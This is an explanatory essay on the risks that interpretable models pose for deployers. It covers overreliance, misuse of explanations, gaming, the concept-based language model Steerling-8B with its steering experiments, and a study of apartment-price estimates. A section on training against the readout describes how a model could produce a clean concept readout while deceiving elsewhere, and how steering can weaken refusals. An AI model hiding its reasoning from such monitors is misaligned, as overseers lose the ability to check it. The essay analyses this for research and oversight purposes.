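# Risks of deploying more capable interpretable models, and safeguards for deployers

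## Interpretable models, their deployers and the three risks

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past cases how to turn inputs, such as a loan applicant's debts, into an output, such as the chance that the applicant will repay. In many models the calculation uses millions of numbers and nobody can follow it. An interpretable model is designed so that a person can see how the inputs, or named concepts inside the model, produce the output. Doctors have used small interpretable models for decades to score patients on short lists of points, but large ones are new. In 2026 Steerling-8B, a language model built to show its concepts, extended interpretable design to billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

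Interpretable models carry three risks for the organisations that deploy them: people may trust a model too much because they can see inside it, someone may misuse the explanations, and anyone who knows what a model measures can try to game it. How serious each risk is depends a good deal on the kind of explanation people see, since "explanation" can mean different things.

### One refused loan, explained three ways

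Take an invented lender that scores applicants by a weighted sum. Everyone starts with 600 points. The lender adds 5 for each year since the applicant first opened an account, subtracts 40 for each late payment in the past two years, and subtracts 2 for each percentage point of the applicant's credit limit in use. It approves anyone who reaches 500. An applicant with an eight-year-old account and two late payments, who owes $4,500 on a limit of $10,000, gets

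600 + (5 × 8) − (40 × 2) − (2 × 45) = 470

and the lender refuses the loan.

Here the weights are the whole explanation. Anyone can redo the sum and see that credit use lowered the score slightly more than the late payments did. They can also work out a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. The applicant would have had 510 points with one fewer late payment, or exactly 500 with credit use of 30%. Because these explanations come directly from the calculation, they are faithful, meaning that they match what actually produced the output.

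However, Lipton (2018) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a weighted sum over enough inputs can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. A weight's meaning also depends on the model's other inputs. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. So the 40 points describe how the lender's model treats a late payment, but they don't establish how late payments relate to anyone's ability to repay. For models too big to read weight by weight, designers can add a concept bottleneck, a layer that passes the prediction through named, human-readable concepts.

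Now suppose the lender buys an opaque model, one that is too complicated to follow or that its maker keeps secret. A post-hoc explanation is an account of such a model's output that a separate method computes after training. SHAP, a common method, produces a feature attribution, which is a score for how much each input contributed to the output. It starts from the average output, adds this applicant's inputs one at a time, records how far each one moves the output, and averages each input's effect over the possible orders of adding them. The refused applicant might get −70 for late payments, −65 for credit use and +5 for account age.

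These numbers look like the weighted sum, but they instead compare one applicant with an average. Nobody can infer from the −70 what one fewer late payment would do, because the model may treat a second late payment differently from a first. The numbers are also usually estimates. Twenty inputs can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so the software takes shortcuts, and Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that two runs with different random seeds can pick out different inputs as important.

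A language model asked why it refused an applicant might write that recent late payments point to difficulty in managing debt. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, call this a self-explanation, a justification that a language model produces for its own output. It reads well and may be true, but the model generates it like any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that it matches the calculation behind the refusal. SHAP's numbers at least estimate a defined quantity. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, treat being understandable and being faithful as independent properties, and a self-explanation can easily be understandable without being faithful.

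### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019) that courts, hospitals and others making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She first reasoned that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the opaque model everywhere, it would be the same model and the original would be unnecessary.

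A deployer can at least measure how often an explanation model disagrees with the model it explains, by running both. A worse problem is that the two can give the same outputs for different reasons. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal record and leave out race. Both factors correlate with race in the American data, so an explanation model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with the rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to the COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

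These arguments depend heavily on interpretable models being about as accurate as black boxes. Rudin argues that they usually are when the data are tables of meaningful inputs. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but a program called CORELS found three rules that did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues entered an interpretable model instead, won a prize, and reported no difference in performance between the two approaches. Rudin suggests that finite data often leave many different models almost equally accurate, and that a large enough set of them probably includes a simple one. This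 is a conjecture, and it is best supported for data that someone has already organised into tidy columns.

Interpretable models give deployers a chance to catch errors. Lipton recounts a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma, presumably because hospitals treated such patients more aggressively. Using the model for triage might have deprived those patients of the treatment that kept them alive. A doctor who can see that asthma lowers the score will object at once. Similarly, a judge who could read COMPAS would notice that it leaves out how serious the current crime is. Short models also leave less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of 130-item questionnaires contain at least one mistake.

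Rudin admits that interpretable models take skilled analysts and hard computation to build, and that a company can't easily charge per prediction for a model made of three short rules. Among other remedies, she proposes requiring anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A buyer could ask for that figure even if no law requires it.

### Who causes which risk

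The chance to catch errors helps only if people use it, so it matters who controls the model. The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work, such as a bank or a hospital. A bank that builds its own model is both. The provider knows the training data and chooses the design. The deployer sets the cut-off at 500, decides which staff see the weights and what refused applicants are told, and determines how many cases go through the model. Rudin also points out a problem with incentives, which is that a typing error in a risk score can keep someone in prison for years without any consequences for the score's maker.

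Misplaced trust arises among users, such as the loan officers or doctors who work with a model's output. Trust is an attitude, but the harm comes from behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two because people also rely on systems simply to save time. Overreliance means following a model's output when it is wrong, and is measured by the share of the model's errors that people accept. Underreliance means rejecting an output when it is right, and is measured by the share of correct outputs that people reject.

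Both numbers are necessary. Suppose a loan officer sees 100 recommendations to approve or refuse, 80 of them right. The officer accepts 12 of the 20 wrong ones (60% overreliance) and rejects 8 of the 80 right ones (10% underreliance). The officer corrects 8 errors but introduces 8 others, so the bank's accuracy is 80%, the same as it would have been without the officer.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that researchers disagree about how to treat an officer who agrees with a model's mistake but would have made the same mistake alone. The simple count ignores this case. To tell whether the model misled the officer, researchers have to record the officer's own decision before showing the model's, as most of the studies did.

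Misuse of explanations comes from deployers and providers. One decision usually has several correct explanations, as the refused loan did, so whoever chooses among them can pick the one that suits them. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank whose credit-scoring model uses gender, which many countries forbid. The bank discards every counterfactual that mentions gender and gives the applicant only true statements about income, job tenure and the size of the loan. An honest bank can also do harm by disclosing too much. An applicant who hears that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan has learned part of the bank's scoring rule, and a competitor could learn it too.

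Gaming means changing the information a model or auditor receives to get a better result, without changing what the score or audit is meant to measure. The people being scored do most of it. For example, the applicant described earlier owes $4,500 on a $10,000 limit. If the card company raises the limit to $15,000, credit use drops from 45% to 30%, the score rises to 500, and the lender approves the loan, even though the applicant still owes $4,500. Lipton describes the same tactic with real credit ratings.

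Rudin replies that a scoring system people can game was probably badly designed, and that under a good one they can raise their scores only by becoming better credit risks. This is true of late payments, which people reduce by paying on time, but not of credit use. It is also hard to see how it could be true of fraud detection, where a thief who learns that round sums raise suspicion can charge $497 instead of $500.

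### Why a better model can let more errors through

Overreliance can let more errors through even as a model improves, because people who rarely see an error stop looking for them. In another invented case, a bank runs 1,000 applications through a model that is right 80% of the time, and its staff catch half the errors, missing 100. A new version is right 95% of the time, but the staff, accustomed to seeing correct outputs, catch only a tenth of the errors and miss 45. Pleased with the improvement, the bank triples the volume, and the staff then miss 135.

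| Cases | Accuracy | Errors | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| 3,000 | 95% | 150 | 15 | 135 |

*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the general formula. The number of undetected errors is V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p the chance that an output is wrong, and d the chance that a reviewer detects the error. In the bank's case, p fell to a quarter of its old value while V tripled and 1 − d rose from 0.5 to 0.9. With the new p and d, undetected errors return to their old number at about 2,200 cases. Naito observes that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. Those fell from 100 to 15, so the deployment looks very successful in the bank's own records.

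Whether 135 errors are worse than 100 depends on where the extra 2,000 applications came from. The risk per application has more than halved, from 10% to 4.5%. If loan officers used to decide those 2,000 cases by hand and got more than 4.5% of them wrong, the bank now makes fewer errors in total. Naito holds that the absolute number is what counts when errors do severe harm. This is persuasive for new business, but less so for existing business moved to a better process.

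The drop in checking can be a rational choice rather than laziness. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who can follow a machine's recommendation or incur a cost C to find out the truth. A right decision is worth 1, so checking is worthwhile only while the chance that the recommendation is wrong exceeds C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter checks a recommendation that is 80% likely to be right, because the 20% chance of error exceeds the cost. When recommendations are 95% likely to be right, the chance of error is only 5%, so the recruiter stops checking. The pair's accuracy then falls from 100% to 95% because the machine got better. The model assumes that a check always finds the truth, but Dell'Acqua notes that the tension remains without this simplification. If checks were right only 97% of the time, the recruiter would still check in the first case and stop in the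 second, and accuracy would fall from 97% to 95%. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon conclude that the rarer the errors, the more an employer must pay to keep people watching for them.

An interpretable model could help, because reading a few weights takes less effort than reconstructing a decision from scratch, which lowers C. It could also hurt if a tidy display makes people overconfident. Finding out which effect is larger requires evidence. In one experiment on apartment prices, people missed the mistakes of a model whose workings they could see.

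### The same risks in opaque models

Defenders of interpretable models can fairly reply that opaque models carry the same risks and offer less to inspect. People also accept wrong outputs from opaque models. A bank with an opaque model is freer to pick flattering explanations because outsiders cannot check them against the calculation, whereas any auditor could see a deduction for gender in a weighted sum. Borrowers can game even a secret model by learning from experience what changes their scores. The three risks are therefore a reason for a deployer to pay someone to inspect an interpretable model rather than a reason to prefer an opaque one.

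Afroogh and colleagues, who criticize post-hoc explanation rather than interpretable models, would instead spend the money on having experts verify outputs against real-world results. Doctors validated acetaminophen in much the same way, and have used the painkiller safely for decades without fully knowing how it works. In lending, a bank can't check its refusals this way, because it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

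## Steerling-8B, a language model built to show its concepts

The invented lender's score has three weights, so anyone can check it by hand. Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, has more than 8 billion parameters, so Guide Labs made only the last step of the calculation readable. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, first turns the text into a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state. Nobody can follow that step, but people can inspect how the hidden state is turned into words. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* and don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

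The design extends the concept bottleneck, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 for models that sort inputs into categories. A bottleneck for loans might first estimate concepts such as "stable income" and "recent missed payments", then compute the decision using only a weighted sum of those estimates. A loan officer who knows that the bank itself caused a missed payment could correct that concept and see the decision change. This works if the list of concepts covers everything that matters. Nobody has such a list for language in general, so Guide Labs built a very long one and also had to account for whatever it left out.

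### Where the named concepts come from

Guide Labs used another language model to tag 44 million short passages with words and phrases. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. The language model then named the remaining clusters. The final list has 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them topics, but about 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups and 8 concern alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend. A smaller model then marked which concepts occur in each of 11 billion training passages, and Steerling-8B learned to predict both the words and those marks.

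A concept can have a fluent name even if the cluster behind it is meaningless, so the team showed nine annotators only the most typical words for each of 100 concepts. The annotators recognised a concept in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. In a second round, on 34 concepts, people rated the fit of machine-written names at 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The machine-written names are therefore good when the concept is coherent, but a bank that wants to rely on a particular concept would have to check that concept itself.

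### An exact sum with unnamed parts

To choose a token (a word or piece of a word), Steerling-8B splits the hidden state in three. A small network called the known head gives each named concept an activation between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a direction, a list of 4,096 numbers that the model learned in training. The known part is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its activation. A second small network does the same for 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model formed during training without any labels. The residual is whatever remains:

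hidden state = known part + unknown part + residual

The last layer then scores every token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the hidden state by the token's own list of weights, number by number, and adds up the products. This operation is linear, so scoring the three parts separately and adding the results gives exactly the same answer:

token's score = known contribution + unknown contribution + residual contribution

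The known contribution breaks down into an amount for each concept. Late in training, Guide Labs limited each score to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts, which keeps the list short enough to read.

Suppose the token "refuse" gets +3.0 from known concepts, +1.2 from unknown ones and +0.8 from the residual. These add up exactly to its score of 5.0, but only 60% of the score comes from named concepts. Another 24% comes from concepts without names, and 16% from a residual that has no parts to inspect.

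Only the differences between scores affect which token wins. Suppose "approve" gets +3.0 from named concepts, +0.9 from unknown concepts and +0.1 from the residual, for a score of 4.0. The named concepts contribute equally to both words, so "refuse" gets its entire lead of 1.0 from the unknown concepts (0.3) and the residual (0.7). A list of the top concepts behind "refuse" would look sensible, but it wouldn't explain why the model refused rather than approved.

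People can name some unknown concepts after the fact. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports one for British spelling, one for typographic errors and one for broken Unicode, the garbled characters that appear when software misreads text. Like other post-hoc explanations, these names may not fit. The residual is harder to remove. The team kept it because small models trained without it levelled off at around 31% accuracy, instead of 36%, on HellaSwag, a test of picking the sensible continuation of a passage.

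### The scaling claim and the price in accuracy

Rudin's argument that interpretable models lose little accuracy is best supported for neatly structured tables, and language is very different from that kind of data. Madsen and colleagues trained small language models with and without the concept module, using varying amounts of computing, and concluded that the module imposes a small, fixed penalty rather than one that grows with the model. They also found that all four of their interpretability metrics improved with more computing. The penalty is small partly because the module's share of the parameters shrinks as the model grows, from about 89% when the rest of the model has 10 million parameters to about 4% in Steerling-8B.

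Evidence is thinner for larger models. Among the small models with concepts, the largest computing budget was about 31 times the smallest, and Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times more than the largest. The curve that Madsen and colleagues fitted to the small models still predicted ordinary performance well, giving an error of 2.61 on unseen text when the actual error was 2.72. Forecasts of interpretability were mixed. One curve predicted a concept independence loss (lower is better) of 2.157, and another predicted 0.624. The actual loss after mid-training was 1.550, which is better than the first forecast but much worse than the second.

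There is no opaque version of Steerling-8B to compare it with, so estimates of how much performance is lost by making the model interpretable at full size have to rely on comparisons with other developers' models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing.

| Version | Steerling-8B | Lowest peer | Highest peer | Average of peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, seven benchmarks | 51.6 | 48.2 | 67.3 | 57.8 |
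| Instruction-tuned, six benchmarks | 33.6 | 27.9 | 55.4 | 45.4 |

The base model, which only continues text, scores 11% below the average of its peers. The instruction-tuned version, which answers requests and is the one a deployer would normally want, scores 26% below. The two sets of benchmarks differ, so the gap may not have widened by that much. Some of the gap surely comes from the model's smaller computing budget rather than from the concepts. Whatever the cause, a bank that chose this model would have more errors to catch, and would be relying on the visible concepts to help its staff catch them.

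### What the four metrics measure

Guide Labs trained the model in three stages: pretraining on general text, mid-training with more mathematics and code, and post-training on instructions and answers. It measured interpretability after each stage.

| Metric | Better | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
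| Known concept alignment (1–5) | higher | 3.730 | 3.770 | 3.810 |
| Concept independence loss | lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |

Concept loss compares the concepts that the known head finds in unseen text with the marks from the annotating model. A low value, such as 0.002, doesn't by itself show that the head is accurate. The annotating model assigned only about eight of the 33,732 concepts per passage in one large test, so a head that ignored the text and gave every concept the same 8 in 33,732 chance would also score about 0.002. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports a more useful figure, an AUC of 96.2%. This means that the head scores a concept that is present above one that is absent in roughly 96 of 100 comparisons. Both figures measure agreement with the annotating model's marks, which may themselves be wrong.

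Concept contribution rose to 0.893, which means that about 89% of a score, counted by absolute size, comes through the concept module rather than the residual. This limits how much can be hidden from a deployer in the residual, but it doesn't show how much of the score comes from named concepts, because the module also includes unknown ones. For example, the score for "refuse" has a concept contribution of 84%, and it would still be 84% if named concepts supplied 0.2 and unknown ones 4.0. A high value is also to be expected, because Guide Labs trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the known ones miss.

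To measure known concept alignment, a language model looks at the tokens that each concept's direction favours most and rates how well they match the concept's name. An average of 3.81 means that most of the tokens fit, with some noise. The model that gives the ratings also named the concepts, which isn't ideal. The metric covers each direction in isolation, so it can't show that a concept was active for the right reason in a particular answer.

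Only concept independence loss, which measures linear overlap between the known and unknown parts, got worse, rising by 85% in post-training. (The paper's text says that it "does decrease", but the figures show an increase, and the text goes on to discuss greater overlap.) Overlap matters because the same idea can then be represented partly by a named concept and partly outside it. The list of named concepts would understate that idea's effect, and turning down the named concept would leave the rest of the idea active. Madsen and colleagues don't know why the loss rose, but suggest that concepts may behave differently in questions and answers than in ordinary prose. Another possible explanation is that the two parts got larger. The loss grows with their size as well as their correlation, so if both became 17% larger, it would rise by 85% with no extra correlation. Until someone separates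 these two effects, a deployer should assume that the named concepts are less cleanly separated from the unknown part in the post-trained version it would use.

### Similar training text, and PRISM

Steerling-8B offers two other kinds of explanation. One is feature attribution, which estimates how much each word of the prompt influenced the output. Methods like SHAP have to simulate missing inputs, and an opaque model may not have been trained on the substitutes they use. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden tokens, so these methods can replace a word with the hidden-token marker, which was part of its training.

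The other lists training passages next to the answer. The software averages the hidden states over a chunk of the answer, and a small translator network converts the result into the format of a separate embedding model. The embedding model turns passages into lists of numbers so that similar passages get similar lists. A search then returns the closest of the 11 billion training passages. This is a post-hoc explanation, even though Steerling-8B is interpretable by design.

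To claim that a passage caused an answer is to claim that the answer would have been different if the passage had been missing from the training data. Testing that directly requires retraining the model without the passage. Similarity is much weaker evidence. The model may have learned the same fact from thousands of passages, in which case removing the closest one changes nothing, and a passage that did matter may look nothing like the answer. Madsen and colleagues explicitly don't claim causal influence. The company's publicity is less careful. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) promises to trace outputs to the documents "that shaped" them, but one of its own examples shows the problem. It traces a story about a mathematician in a town called Mathville to a blurb for a school mystery and a description of a visit to a farm. Both are children's writing, but there's no particular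 reason to think that either one produced the story. A deployer facing a copyright complaint shouldn't treat a list of similar passages as evidence of copying, or an empty list as a defence.

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ties explanations more closely to training data than Steerling-8B does. Its model, PRISM, also comes partly from Guide Labs. PRISM replaces named concepts with prototypes, which are learned points in the space of hidden states that training pulls towards clusters of real examples. Each prediction is a sum of a few prototypes with non-negative weights, plus a residual. PRISM's explanations therefore take the form "this looks like those cases", while Steerling-8B's take the form "this is about that topic". Another language model names the prototypes only after training, so PRISM gives up the advantage of a fixed vocabulary. Unlike Steerling-8B,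 PRISM was compared with ordinary models trained in the same way. At sizes from 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters, the PRISM models either beat the ordinary ones or came within 2.5 percentage points of them on average.

### Steering by concept

Since each concept has a direction, people can also steer the text towards a concept by adding its direction to the hidden state, or away from it by subtracting the direction. Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, present a chatbot with a button for this. When they ask it about African fauna and turn up "Marine Sea Life", it writes about fish.

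Steering did not work very well at first. After pretraining, Guide Labs tested it on 72 concepts and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2 for how strongly they expressed the concept and for writing quality. Steering scored 1.072 for concept expression and 0.972 for quality. Asking for the concept in the prompt expressed it slightly less strongly but produced much better writing, with scores of 0.908 and 1.588. Roughly a third of the concepts never activated at any steering strength, a failure the team associates with rarer concepts. Guide Labs then trained the model to activate a concept when someone injects its direction, and to favour words typical of that concept. The steering scores rose to 1.247 and 1.064.

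The strongest argument for steering is that it can make a model safer. In *Alignment Without Retraining*, Guide Labs used prompts that drew harmful answers from the base model 80% of the time. Suppressing the concepts involved, or copying in the pattern of concepts behind a refusal, reduced that rate to 29%. This is a large drop for a method that needs no retraining, but many harmful answers remain. The post doesn't report how many harmless requests the model would refuse under the same settings, which a company running a help desk would want to know.

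Plant and Guo's hiring example is much less convincing. When the chatbot describes a computer scientist as a man, they suppress "Person-Role Nouns" and the description becomes gender neutral. They conclude that people can be more confident in using the chatbot for hiring. But changing the wording of a description doesn't establish that the model ranks women's applications fairly, and cleaner wording might even make a remaining bias harder to spot.

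Anyone who can adjust the model's concepts can weaken good behaviour as well as bad, because turning down warnings or refusals is the same operation as turning down violence. A lender could make its loan assistant say less about fees. An auditor who read only the prompts would miss this, because steering doesn't change them. Guide Labs has published the base model's weights, so anyone who downloads them can adjust any concept. People can manipulate opaque models too, but a searchable list of named concepts makes it easier.

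Even an honest operator can't be sure that steering a concept will have the effect its label describes. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector, the same kind of object as a concept's direction, to produce four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steered well for one task but steered for an unrelated task when added together. These experiments used common language models, and Hewitt deliberately searched for such vectors, so they don't show that Steerling-8B's concepts are mislabelled. But they are relevant to the "concept algebra" in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), which lets users add, remove and combine concepts. Steerling-8B's last layer is linear, but steering also acts on earlier layers, which aren't.

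### The objection to training on the readout

When Guide Labs announced the model, a post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objected to the whole approach. Guide Labs trains the model to produce concept activations that match labels, then offers those activations as an explanation. The post calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same readout that people use to check it. The model could learn to produce a good-looking readout while doing its actual computation elsewhere. The same worry applies to the written reasoning of language models.

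Madsen and colleagues would reply that the concepts lie on the path to the output and aren't a side display. If someone turns a concept down and holds everything else fixed, the token's score changes by exactly the amount listed. This answers the crudest form of the objection.

The residual weakens this reply. In ordinary use, the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. If someone replaced both concept networks with random ones, the residual would absorb the difference, and the model would write the same words with a completely different explanation. So the architecture alone doesn't ensure that the model's output depends on the concepts. Guide Labs randomly dropped parts of the residual during training to stop the model from depending on it, and reported in its release announcement that removing the residual altogether had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is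 evidence that the known and unknown concepts together carry most of the information, but it can't show that the named ones do so alone.

Even when a concept is on the path, its label may be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender, a failure known as concept leakage. The listed contribution would be exactly correct, but a bank that saw "sports" in its explanations would not know that it was using gender. During pretraining, Guide Labs guarded against this by often feeding the correct labels forward in place of the model's own activations. It phased this out in mid-training because no correct labels exist when the model is in use.

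Still, the strength of this objection depends on the kind of training. Guide Labs rewards the model for labelling text accurately, which creates no obvious incentive for concealment. The objection would be far stronger if training penalized a model for activating a concept such as "deception", since the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to deceive while activating a different concept. Madsen and colleagues propose something close to this for future versions, with rewards that depend on which concepts a model uses to decide.

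An intervention test could show whether a listed concept drives the model's decisions in a particular use. Suppose a loan assistant refuses applicants and lists "late payments" as the main concept. A tester writes down what should happen without that concept, switches it off, and reruns 1,000 applications. The tester has to hold the residual fixed, because recomputing it would cancel the change. If the explanation is right, refusals should fall among applicants with late payments and stay the same among the others. If nothing changes, either the concept had no effect on the decisions or a copy of it remains among the unknown concepts. If decisions also change for people who always paid on time, the label omits part of what the concept represents. Switching off random concepts of similar size provides a baseline, since any disturbance might flip a few decisions.

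The steering scores come closest to such a test in Guide Labs' own work, but the company had trained the model to respond to steering, so they are weak evidence of what the concepts do without it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study from outside the company, replaced Steerling-8B's concept activations with chosen values, ran related experiments on an opaque model of similar size, and concluded, in the words of its title, that such methods "cannot correct language model errors". This counts against using steering to fix wrong answers. It doesn't prove the sceptics right, because a concept can influence an answer and still be the wrong thing to change when the answer is mistaken.

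## Apartment prices: a visible model whose mistakes people missed

Part of the case for interpretable models is that people who can see how a model works will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with 3,800 people and a model far simpler than Steerling-8B. They preregistered their four experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data. The participants, Americans who did small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, usually with a model's help.

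### Same predictions, different displays

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four displays, or to a fifth group that had no model. The displays combined two choices. The model used either two of the features or all eight, and people either saw its coefficients (the weights in its sum) or saw a black box. The two-feature model was

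price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added weights for the other six features. For the ordinary apartments, the researchers chose only those where the two models' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Everyone therefore saw the same prediction for the same apartment, so any difference in behaviour between the groups had to come from the display. Comparing a real interpretable model with a real opaque one would usually mix up the effect of the display with the effect of a difference in accuracy.

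Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. They then priced twelve new ones without feedback. For each apartment they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. This produced two measures:

simulation error = |m − u_m|

deviation = |m − u_a|

Here m is the model's prediction, u_m is the participant's guess at that prediction, and u_a is the participant's own estimate of the price. Suppose someone expects the model to predict $1.0 million, sees that it predicts $1.2 million, and then estimates the price at $1.1 million. The simulation error is $200,000 and the deviation is $100,000. A low simulation error means the person understands what the model does, while a low deviation means the person follows it.

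### Better understanding, no closer following

These averages for the ten ordinary apartments come from the version of the paper published in 2021:

| Display | Simulation error | Deviation | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
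| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers expected, people who saw the clear two-feature model predicted its output much better than the other groups did. The group that saw eight coefficients did worse than the groups with a black box.

The researchers also expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the opaque eight-feature one, but this did not happen. The difference between $155,000 and $151,000 is well within what chance would produce. People reported more confidence in the clear model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't act on it. That difference in confidence disappeared in the second experiment, which repeated the first with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants. A deployer who surveys staff about their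 trust in a model could easily misjudge how much they rely on it.

The model's average error on these ten apartments was about $180,000. Participants who had the model were more accurate than people who didn't, but whichever display they saw, they would have been more accurate on average if they had copied its predictions instead of adjusting them.

Deviation can't separate people whom the model swayed from people who already agreed with it. The third experiment, with 1,000 people, therefore used weight of advice, a standard measure in research on how people take advice:

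weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction and u₂ is the estimate afterwards. Someone who moves from $800,000 to $1.1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.2 million has covered $300,000 of a $400,000 gap, so the weight is 0.75. Ignoring the model gives a weight of 0, and adopting its prediction gives a weight of 1. Again, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference in this weight between the clear two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one. Labelling the black box a "human expert" made no difference either.

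### Three bathrooms in 726 square feet

The last two apartments in the test were there to fool the model. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model priced it at

(3 × $350,000) + (726 × $1,000) − $260,000 = $1,516,000

The model would have priced the same apartment at $816,000 if it had one bathroom. It adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the apartment's other features. That works well enough on ordinary apartments, where extra bathrooms tend to come with extra bedrooms. Of the twenty ordinary apartments in the experiment, all five with two bathrooms had at least two bedrooms. The coefficient therefore probably includes some of the value of a larger home, which the model then adds to the price of a tiny apartment with extra bathrooms. The eight-feature model included bedrooms and still predicted $1,475,960, because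 a weighted sum can't make a bathroom's value depend on the number of bedrooms.

People who could see the coefficients had enough information to work this out, and the researchers expected them to correct the price more than people who saw a black box. Instead, their estimates stayed closer to the inflated prediction. The second experiment gave the same result.

The other apartment was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, and the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. The evidence from this apartment is less clear. In both experiments, deviation from the model did not differ significantly between the clear and black-box groups, perhaps because two bathrooms are not unusual enough. Yet people who saw a clear model made significantly larger errors about the sale price. These results are hard to reconcile, because an estimate between the sale price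 and the model's prediction can only move closer to one by moving equally far from the other, so a difference in one measure should appear in both. Estimates outside that range might explain the mismatch. The case against visible coefficients therefore depends mainly on the three-bathroom apartment. The two-bathroom apartment does show that a model can do harm, since people without one priced it more accurately than people with one.

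### Making an estimate first, and flagging odd cases

In the third experiment, people with a clear model corrected the three-bathroom apartment's price as much as everyone else did. The main change was that participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard about any model. This probably made them look at each apartment properly, and they could see their first estimate on the screen when they gave their final one. But the researchers compared separate experiments rather than randomly assigning people to estimate first or not. The third experiment also had a shorter practice phase and did not ask people to guess the model's prediction. Estimating first is a promising precaution, but a direct test would give stronger evidence for it.

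A pilot for the same experiment gave another reason to collect estimates early. For each apartment, people gave an estimate, saw the model's prediction and then revised their estimate. Those with the clear two-feature model soon began to make first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, presumably because they had learned the coefficients. Bauer (2023) likewise found that feature-based explanations changed how people weighed information, in research that included real-estate experts. Learning the coefficients is useful for ordinary apartments, but a person who has learned to add $350,000 per bathroom has also learned the model's mistake.

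The fourth experiment did test its remedy directly. The researchers gave 800 people the two-feature model, either clear or as a black box, and showed half of each group a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They used the three-bathroom apartment again and added a more extreme one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. The average estimates were:

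| Apartment | Model's price | Clear, no warning | Black box, no warning | Clear, warning | Black box, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 sq ft | $1.52m | $1.43m | $1.32m | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 350 sq ft | $1.14m | $1.03m | $0.92m | $0.89m | $0.84m |

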